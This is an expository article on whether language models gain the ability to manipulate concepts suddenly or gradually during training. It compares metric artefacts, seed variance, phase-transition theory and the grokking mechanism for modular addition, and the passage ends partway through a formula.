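# Sudden jumps in how language models manipulate concepts during training, compared with the gradual learning behind grokking

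## Concepts, generalisation and the two kinds of change

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one piece at a time through a very large number of small corrections. Its average error usually falls smoothly during training, but individual abilities often appear suddenly. For much of training, a model may be unable to change one property of a text, such as its tense or how angry it sounds, without altering the rest. A little later, it succeeds almost every time. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network at such moments. Training may have built the ability slowly, with no visible effect on the output until the end, or the network's internal mechanisms may themselves have changed quickly.

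Grokking is the standard example of a network building a general solution gradually. A small network fits its training examples early but answers held-out examples correctly only much later. Measurements inside networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) suggest that the general solution grew throughout this delay. By contrast, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that image generators gained control over concepts such as colour and size suddenly, even in their internal representations. Both findings rest mainly on small networks and artificial data, so it remains open whether language models learn to manipulate concepts suddenly or gradually.

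### Training by next-token prediction

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that really came next, and the training loss is the average over all T positions:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t; θ)

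Here θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. The loss is about 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and rises to about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

In one gradient step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

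θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the update to the weights. A training run makes many thousands of these updates, usually with an optimiser that rescales them separately for each weight.

The loss averages over all kinds of predictions, so it is a poor measure of any single skill. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1 within a few hundred steps, the overall loss falls by only 0.004. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend using measures that target one capability and evaluating them repeatedly during training.

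Checkpoints and seeds make that possible. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run, which researchers can test or dissect long afterwards. Some developers publish whole series of them, as with Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text. A seed is the random number that determines the initial weights and often the order of the data. Repeating a run with a different seed helps to separate what the training set-up reliably produces from what happened by chance in one run. According to Barez and colleagues, capabilities mostly emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

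### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and hands on the sum. The running total is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) is its content after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

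h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vectors plus everything earlier components have added, so researchers can study how much each component contributed. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head then scores how closely the query at one position matches the key at another. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, known as the attention pattern, and the head adds a mixture of the values, weighted this way, to the stream. For instance, a head that always puts its weight on the previous token carries information about that token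 one position forward.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In Barez and colleagues' account, attention heads mainly route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts. This rough division suggests two reasons a model might lack a skill. It may not have the right information at the right position, or it may have the information there but lack the computation to use it.

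### Concepts and concept directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Experiments on manipulation need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property that can vary in the data independently of other properties. Park and colleagues formalise this by assuming that a list of independent numbers z = (z₁, z₂, …), one per concept, generates each item. If z₁ represents colour, changing it changes only the colour. Ordinary text fits this assumption only roughly. Angry letters also differ from calm ones in vocabulary and subject, so a model trained on them may well learn the combination rather than anger alone.

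Many concepts appear to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, the vectors that pass through the network. A common way to find one is to average the activations over angry texts, average them over calm texts, and subtract:

v = mean(h | angry) − mean(h | calm)

Projecting a new activation h onto v estimates how strongly the concept is present. Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activation, h + αv, which should push the output towards anger. The steering test matters more here because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output, whereas a consistent change in output after an intervention is evidence of causal influence.

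The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts are directions, holds for some concepts and not for others. Even where a direction works, other structures in the same model may carry the concept too. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example: moving activations along a single direction can make a chat model more or less inclined to decline requests. Directions also drift between checkpoints, so a direction found late in training may fail on an early checkpoint either because the concept was absent or because it lay along a different direction.

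### Three senses of "new"

A model that represents the concepts of tense and anger may not be able to use them in novel ways. Studies differ in what they count as novel, so results for one definition do not necessarily apply to another.

The most precisely defined sense of generalisation is producing an **unseen combination of known concepts**. Suppose the training texts include calm letters in the present and past tenses, but angry letters only in the present tense. To write an angry letter in the past tense, the model must control tone and tense separately. Park and colleagues say that a model has the capability to alter a concept if, starting from any class of items seen in training, it can produce the class that differs in that concept alone. Their definition allows any method of obtaining the output, including an ordinary prompt or an intervention on the activations, which is why they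 can speak of hidden capabilities.

A model can also learn **a new operation on a known concept**. It might reliably distinguish past from present tense but be unable to rewrite a passage from one to the other or count its past-tense verbs. It lacks a computation that takes its representation of tense as input, though the representation itself may not need to change. Grokked addition fits partly under this sense and partly under the previous one, because the test pairs are unseen combinations of familiar numbers, but the network had to learn the operation.

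A model can also **use a concept first defined in the prompt**. A user might define a sentence as "tilted" if its verb comes before its subject, and ask for three tilted sentences about the sea. The weights do not change while the model answers, so training cannot have taught it this particular concept, only a general ability to pick up definitions from context. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, compares a prompt to a tiny dataset: a few examples can establish a labelling convention, a vocabulary or a local rule, but if they are ambiguous the model may infer a shortcut instead. A fair test should therefore compare performance with and without the examples.

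Novelty of any kind is easiest to establish when the experimenter built the training data, because a synthetic dataset can leave out one combination completely. The text used to train a large language model is usually opaque, as Zhao points out, so it is hard to say which cases it covers. A combination that seems new may have occurred in it thousands of times.

### Two curves that look the same from outside

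To illustrate the central contrast, suppose two models learn the same skill and have the same accuracy on held-out cases at every checkpoint. Suppose also that researchers have found an internal measure for each model, from 0 to 1, of how far the mechanism behind the skill has formed.

| Training step | Accuracy, both models | Internal measure, gradual model | Internal measure, abrupt model |
|---|---|---|---|
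| 0 | 2% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 3% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7,000 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 96% | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Someone who sees only the accuracy column cannot distinguish the two models. At step 6,000, the gradual model has more than half of the machinery in place, though its output barely reflects it, while the abrupt model has almost none.

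Zhao supposes that A(t) = Ψ(P(t)), where A(t) is accuracy after t steps, P(t) is the internal measure and Ψ is some function. A can jump while P changes smoothly if Ψ is steep, as when the partly formed solution has to outweigh a competing one before it determines the answer. A can also jump because P itself does. Researchers call a quantity like P a progress measure when it tracks a mechanism forming before the behaviour changes.

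Grokking is usually classed as a gradual change. Barez and colleagues use it as their example of a mismatch between a network's internal development and its measured performance. In their account, the general solution develops while the network still relies on memorised answers, and accuracy jumps once the general solution dominates and the memorising parts disappear. Park and colleagues class their own result as abrupt and explicitly contrast it with grokking, but note that the delayed rise in test performance looks similar in both.

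One well-chosen internal quantity that rises steadily through the plateau is enough to show that a change was gradual at some level. Showing that a change was abrupt at every level would require ruling out every slower quantity that nobody has yet thought to measure, so a claim that a change was internally sudden always depends on the measures tried. It still matters which class a given skill belongs to, because a steadily rising internal quantity could serve as a warning. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to look for such quantities, since a model that acquires capabilities without any prior signal could become more dangerous before anyone had prepared for it.

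### Emergence over steps, size and data

The word "emergence" adds to the confusion because complexity science and machine learning use it differently. In complexity science, it need not refer to speed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes it as the appearance, in a system of many parts, of new higher-level properties that a theory with far fewer variables can capture. Temperature, for example, summarises the motions of countless molecules in one number. In machine learning, the word mostly means that an ability is missing up to some point and present soon after it. Zhao argues that such a claim is incomplete unless it specifies the series of models being compared, the distribution of test questions and the scoring rule.

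The best-known claims concern **model size**. Wei and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on a curve of ability against scale is a different finished model, and their notion of scale combines computation, number of weights and quantity of data. A jump between two sizes doesn't show how either model learned. It can occur even if larger models simply acquire a skill at steadily earlier steps. If developers train every model for the same number of steps, the models large enough to acquire the skill before training ends will succeed, and the smaller ones will fail.

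A change over **training steps** happens within one run, and this is the relevant kind for comparing sudden control over concepts with grokking. Lavie and colleagues instead studied change over the **amount of data**. They compared small attention networks given different numbers of training sequences and found that the loss dropped sharply at about 300 sequences. Their theory describes which attention pattern a given amount of data favours, not whether an optimiser reaches it, so it does not by itself predict a jump at some step of a run. The two kinds of change are hard to separate in language model pretraining, because most steps bring new text. Grokking experiments keep the amount of data fixed by training the network repeatedly on the same small dataset.

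### Phase transitions, strict and loose

Physicists use "phase transition" more narrowly. When water is heated past its boiling point at fixed pressure, its density drops abruptly, although the forces between its molecules vary smoothly. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied, and density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases.

Lavie and colleagues set out the mathematics in a form that applies to networks as well. Let m be the order parameter, and let its probability be proportional to exp(−Λ·s(m)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. When Λ is large, the system almost always sits at the lowest point of s. What matters is how that lowest point moves as the control parameter changes. Take

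s(m) = (r/2)·m² + (u/4)·m⁴, with u > 0.

The minimum is at m = 0 while r is positive and splits into two, at m = ±√(−r/u), once r turns negative. With u = 1, the two minima are at ±0.1 when r = −0.01 and at ±0.2 when r = −0.04. The order parameter grows continuously from zero, but its curve has a kink at r = 0. This is a **second-order transition**, and it has warning signs: as r approaches zero, the minimum at m = 0 flattens and fluctuations grow.

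In a **first-order transition**, s has two separate valleys, and the second becomes deeper than the first. The order parameter jumps from one valley to the other, possibly with no smooth precursor. The jump is sharper in larger systems. If one valley is deeper by 0.01, the shallower one is still about 37% as probable as the deeper when Λ is 100, but only roughly 10⁻⁴⁴ times as probable when Λ is 10,000.

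The curve breaks or kinks only in the limit of infinite Λ. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) concludes from this that phase transitions, in this sense, cannot occur in finite systems. No single network undergoes one, though a family of ever larger networks can approach one, with the curve getting steeper as size increases. Physicists use the term **crossover** for a change that is fast but stays smooth even in the limit. In an experiment of fixed size, a crossover and a true transition can look much the same.

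Machine learning researchers have borrowed the vocabulary without most of these conditions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how training time, learning rate or model scale may replace temperature, and accuracy may replace magnetisation. The physical theory concerned systems in thermal equilibrium, and a network in the middle of training is not in such equilibrium. Barez and colleagues openly use the vocabulary loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, whether or not it is discontinuous. Park and colleagues' hypothesis that concept learning is a phase transition also uses the term loosely. It is based on the finding that several ways of eliciting the ability start working at about the same step, across different seeds, and not on a large-system limit.

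## How to tell a real jump from a measuring effect

A plot of test results can show a jump when the model improved steadily, or a smooth curve when the model learned each underlying skill abruptly. The plot's shape depends on how researchers score the answers, how often they test the model and what they average over. Anyone who claims that a model suddenly gained control over a concept has to account for these choices before examining the network's internals.

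### How steady progress comes to look sudden

Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives an answer one point if every token is right and zero otherwise. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors at different tokens are independent. Then

P(whole answer right) = p^L = exp(−L·ℓ), where ℓ = −log p is the loss per token.

| Chance that one token is right | Loss per token | 10-token answer right | 50-token answer right |
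|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 98% | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points to the score on ten-token answers, and the slightly smaller step from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 47. On 50-token answers, the model looks incapable at 0.90 and competent at 0.998. Rewriting an angry letter in the past tense is this kind of task, since one missed verb makes the answer wrong. If errors tend to fall in the same answers, the curve is less steep than in the table, but it still steepens as per-token accuracy rises.

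Multiple-choice tests have a cut-off too. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.32 scores zero on that question, and it scores full marks once the two swap. If this happens on many questions at about the same training step, accuracy jumps. Small test sets add to the effect by hiding early improvement. On 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting none right, and at 0.5% it still has a 61% chance, so a fivefold improvement will probably go unnoticed.

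The horizontal axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. For example, if a skill's score rises in exact proportion to the number of steps and reaches 100% at step 100,000, it is only at 10% by step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every factor of ten the same width, those first 10,000 steps fill four-fifths of the plot, and the other 90 points of improvement are squeezed into the last fifth. A linear axis compresses early changes. On one that runs to step 143,000, an improvement spread between steps 500 and 2,000 is almost a vertical line, even though the amount of training quadruples over that range. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a transition that is visible on a linear axis, in a model of 3.6 million weights that learned Shakespeare character by character. But one of its measures is the number of correctly formed words,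 and a word is correct only if all its characters are, so the exact-match arithmetic applies there as well.

A gradual change can look like a sudden jump if it happens between two checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the public Pythia checkpoints to study jumps in single runs. These checkpoints come at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A whole run covers about 300 billion tokens, so neighbouring late checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. A skill that took 800 steps to form could therefore look instantaneous.

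### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about these effects concerned abilities that only larger models have. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted test scores against training compute, measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply at 2·10²² FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion weights. On another test, about the meaning of words in context, Google's PaLM scored at chance with 62 billion weights and above chance with 540 billion. The larger PaLM used roughly ten times the compute, and the plot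 has no PaLM model in between.

Wei and colleagues themselves raised the problem with exact match. On six BIG-Bench tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answers, which improved with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought the scoring rule did not fully explain the jumps. Classification tasks showed jumps too, even though their answers are too short for errors to compound, and the loss curves could not be used to predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply. The evidence from classification is weaker than it looks, because classification accuracy also has a cut-off between right and wrong.

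In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that, for a fixed set of model outputs, apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities, while linear or continuous ones produce smooth and predictable change. For three-digit addition, Schaeffer and his colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with credit for each correct digit. Larger models then got steadily more digits right, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts. The researchers did not deny that large models can do things small ones can't, but they disputed the claim that such abilities arrive suddenly and without warning.

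Jason Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is a good reply for someone who wants to use the model, but it doesn't address whether anything changed suddenly inside it. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic raised a stronger objection, that some jumps remain with continuous metrics and even when the model has to predict only one step. The partial-credit score can also hide sudden changes, because adding three-digit numbers involves several skills, including carrying, and an average over digits can rise smoothly even if a model acquires each skill abruptly.

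Later work has mostly looked for jumps that a better metric doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a Brier score of 0.75, and one that gives the right option 0.4 and the others 0.2 each has 0.48. All three measures started to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

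This is decent evidence against the idea that the cut-off in accuracy scoring created the whole effect. It's less useful for judging how quickly the change happened, because the horizontal axis is pretraining loss, which falls very slowly late in training. A sharp bend on that axis may therefore stretch over a large share of the run.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and presents this theoretical result as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that some abilities have a threshold in size, but not that they appear suddenly during training, since a network with enough layers could still learn the task gradually.

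Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They say it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Real jumps that disappear in an average

If a network learns thousands of skills, each abruptly and each at a different time, its average loss can fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this. Their quantization hypothesis supposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not learned, and that networks learn the most useful quanta first. It also supposes that the need for them follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with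 a share of predictions

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0.

Say that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L(n) ≈ a + C·n^−α,

where C is a constant. Every new quantum is a step down, but when n is large the steps are so small that the staircase looks like a slope. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the part of the loss above a falls with training steps S as S^(−α/(α+1)), which is again a smooth power law.

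To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on 500 subtasks at once. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Separate control bits identified the subtask. They set α to 0.4, which makes the tenth most common subtask about 25 times rarer than the most common, and the hundredth about 630 times rarer. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, but the overall loss fell smoothly.

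The evidence for language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single quantum. For most tokens it improved at several sizes. That fits the hypothesis if those predictions depend on many quanta, but it fits gradual learning equally well. They call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one model of each size, so a sharp drop on one token may have been due to the random seed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later found that the theory predicts well how loss falls with the number of weights but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps, which is the prediction that matters for jumps within a run.

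### Splitting the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such buried jumps without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each example separately and divides it among different directions in which the weights moved.

The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. At regular intervals during training, the program finds the direction of strongest curvature that it hasn't already collected. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two neighbouring checkpoints is then roughly

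⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + a correction for curvature.

At each training step, moving the weights along a direction b changes an example's loss by roughly the slope of that loss along b times how far the weights moved along b. Adding these changes up over training gives a separate loss curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves along the same direction have a similar shape.

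The researchers tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they clustered the examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions well, because the model learned the digits at different times. The groups did not isolate carrying. In the best one, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. The ordinary loss was flat after about step 1,000, but 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough after that point. None of the clusters made from ordinary loss curves did. In a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, the clusters often matched grammatical patterns, such as predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

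The result for carrying is good evidence that a model can keep learning a specific skill while its total loss stays flat. The 35.5% is the share of clusters whose main change came late, but it is little evidence of how sharp that change was. The definition places a breakthrough where a curve's rate of change shifts most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point. The split also depends on the chosen directions. A fall in loss along one direction is a calculated contribution to the total change. Movement along another direction may partly cancel it, and the fall may not appear in the predictions of any actual checkpoint.

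### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Averaging over training runs has the same smoothing effect. Suppose that 30%, 50% and 70% of runs learn a task at three increasing model sizes, and that each run scores 90% if it learns the task and zero if it doesn't. The average score rises gradually from 27% to 45% to 63%, even though every individual run scores either 90% or zero.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern by training far more seeds than usual. One experiment trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 seeds at each size, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, runs that mostly succeeded and runs that mostly failed. As size increased, the average score and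 the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped once success became more likely than failure.

Exact match is misleading for answers as long as a 40-digit sum, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score. They took the largest loss on any single token in each test problem and averaged it over all the problems. The runs still fell into two groups. The successful group also appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with only one run per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

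Pretrained language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for the model with 0.5 billion weights. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more, and above 20% every run reached about 25% or better. The loss on the answers also split across seeds (p < 0.001 in a test for more than one peak), but the ordinary training loss had a single peak. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so the split mostly reflects which models had learned to reply in the required format, not a sudden gain in knowledge.

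In a third experiment, which comes closer to concept manipulation, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. Only the second rule turns "The cat that can't swim can run" into "Can the cat that can't swim run?" On test sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero, although all had trained on the same mixture of data. The larger models nearly always applied one rule consistently, and which rule they applied depended on the random seed.

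These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly the models learned. They do show that a plot with one run per model size can show a false jump or hide a real one. A curve may jump only because the run at one size used a seed that failed and the run at the next size used one that succeeded. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds produced a sharp jump as size increased and others produced nearly a straight line, with identical data and settings.

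### Six tests for a claimed jump

The tests below apply to one skill, measured on a fixed set of cases that the model did not see in training.

1. The jump survives a continuous metric. The safest choice is the log-probability of the correct answer, token by token. Continuity alone isn't enough, because p¹⁰ is continuous and still steep. Even plain probability can mislead: if the log-probability rises evenly, the probability may go from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and nearly 1, and the first three values all look like zero on a plot. A jump that passes did not come from a cut-off in the scoring. It may still have had a long hidden build-up, since in grokking the test loss, itself a continuous metric, also drops sharply after a plateau. A smooth result does not settle the matter either if the metric averages several skills.

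2. The jump survives denser checkpoints. Researchers can restart from the last checkpoint before the jump and save the weights every ten steps instead of every thousand. This rules out an effect of sparse sampling and replaces "sudden" with a number of steps, which readers can compare with the length of the plateau. It can't identify the cause. A change in the learning rate or in the data at that step could also produce a real and rapid improvement.

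3. The jump appears in single runs, and preferably on single examples. This guards against a smooth average of abrupt runs, and against a false jump made by joining up different models. One run might be a fluke, so the test needs several seeds. The seeds don't have to agree on the timing: Baherwani and colleagues compared ten Pythia seeds per size and found that the same skill appeared at widely different steps. Lining the curves up at the moment of the jump, before averaging them, preserves their shape. The test concerns behaviour only, and a gradual internal build-up would pass it.

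4. An internal measure moves at the same time. If an attention pattern or a concept direction changes within the same few hundred steps as the output, the jump is more than a feature of the scoring. Coincidence in time does not establish cause, and some other quantity may have been rising all along, as the progress measures for grokking do. The level of detail matters too. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly learned to continue repeated sequences, and their combined effect on the output was abrupt.

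5. An intervention fails before the jump and works after it. If adding a concept direction to the activations already produces the right output at an early checkpoint, the model had a hidden capability. If several different interventions all begin to work at about the same step, a complete but unused mechanism becomes less likely. It remains possible that nobody tried the right intervention, or that the concept direction had drifted. Interventions that import material from a later checkpoint answer a different question. When Baherwani and colleagues copied later attention patterns into the checkpoint before a jump, they recovered most of the skill, which indicates which part was missing and does not show that the earlier model already had the ability.

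6. The jump sharpens as the system grows. This is the only one of the tests that bears on phase transitions in the physicist's sense. A suitable measure is the number of steps between 10% and 90% of the improvement, divided by the step at which half of it has happened, because larger models may simply learn everything in fewer steps. If this ratio keeps shrinking as networks get larger, a crossover of fixed width becomes unlikely. The task and the metric have to stay the same across sizes, since longer answers would make an exact-match curve steeper on their own. A few finite sizes can't prove that the limit is truly discontinuous, and a jump that doesn't sharpen may still be a fast and real change in the one model that matters.

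## How grokking works in small models

Grokking experiments use tasks so small that researchers can list every possible question and hold some back from training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on incomplete tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stood for an operation such as addition or division, and tested whether the models could fill in the missing entries. Each number was an arbitrary token, so a model could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

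### The original experiment

The best-known run used division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. The model got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, presumably because the model was giving higher probability to wrong answers.

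In this run, the delay before accuracy rose was more remarkable than the speed of the rise. The rise looks steep on a logarithmic axis, but it took several hundred thousand steps, far longer than the network had needed to fit its training data.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set did not grow. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose roughly together, so there was little delay. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the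 table.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, helped generalisation more than any other change to the training method. With it, models needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most of the alternatives. The division run was trained without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin, so any explanation of grokking based on weight decay has to account for that run.

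### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network had learned by the end of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised after roughly 10,000 steps.

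The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding modulo 113 is like turning a wheel with 113 notches. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then adds a and b in three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of a and b on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine them, using the school formulas for the sum of two angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
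3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single value of k does not clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. For 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, k = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbour 38 a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies. For the answer 38, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five count equally, 38 gets a total of about −2 and 37 gets 5.

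A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Interventions on those scores give better evidence that the network relied on this method. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network computed was slightly harmful.

### Progress measures and the three phases

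Knowing the final method allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the researchers keep only the key frequencies in the output and delete the rest. It falls once the general method can give good answers by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when they delete the key frequencies and keep the rest. A network that relies on memorised answers barely needs the key frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. The measure rises as the network comes to depend on the general method even for pairs it has already memorised.

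These measures divide the training run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup phases. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation.

| Measure | Memorisation (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls quickly | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
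| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises gradually | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

Grokking is called gradual because the network moves from memorised answers to the general method over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. Training and test loss do not reflect this change as it happens. The test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers.

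Not everything inside the network changed gradually. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup. The weights also became concentrated on a few frequencies quite sharply during cleanup. Someone who had tracked only this concentration would have concluded that the internals changed at about the same time as the behaviour. The case for gradual change rests on excluded and restricted loss, and it is a good case because both measures track the computation that produces the right answers.

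Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. They therefore could not have computed either measure at step 5,000 of a new run, and they say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. They found similar phases in networks of other sizes and with other primes and random seeds.

In an additional experiment, networks given enough training data showed no gap between training and test loss, but both losses still dropped sharply partway through training. A sharp drop can therefore happen without memorisation, though memorisation may explain why test loss falls later than training loss in grokking.

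### Why the general circuit wins

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to keep changing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is the cost of large weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

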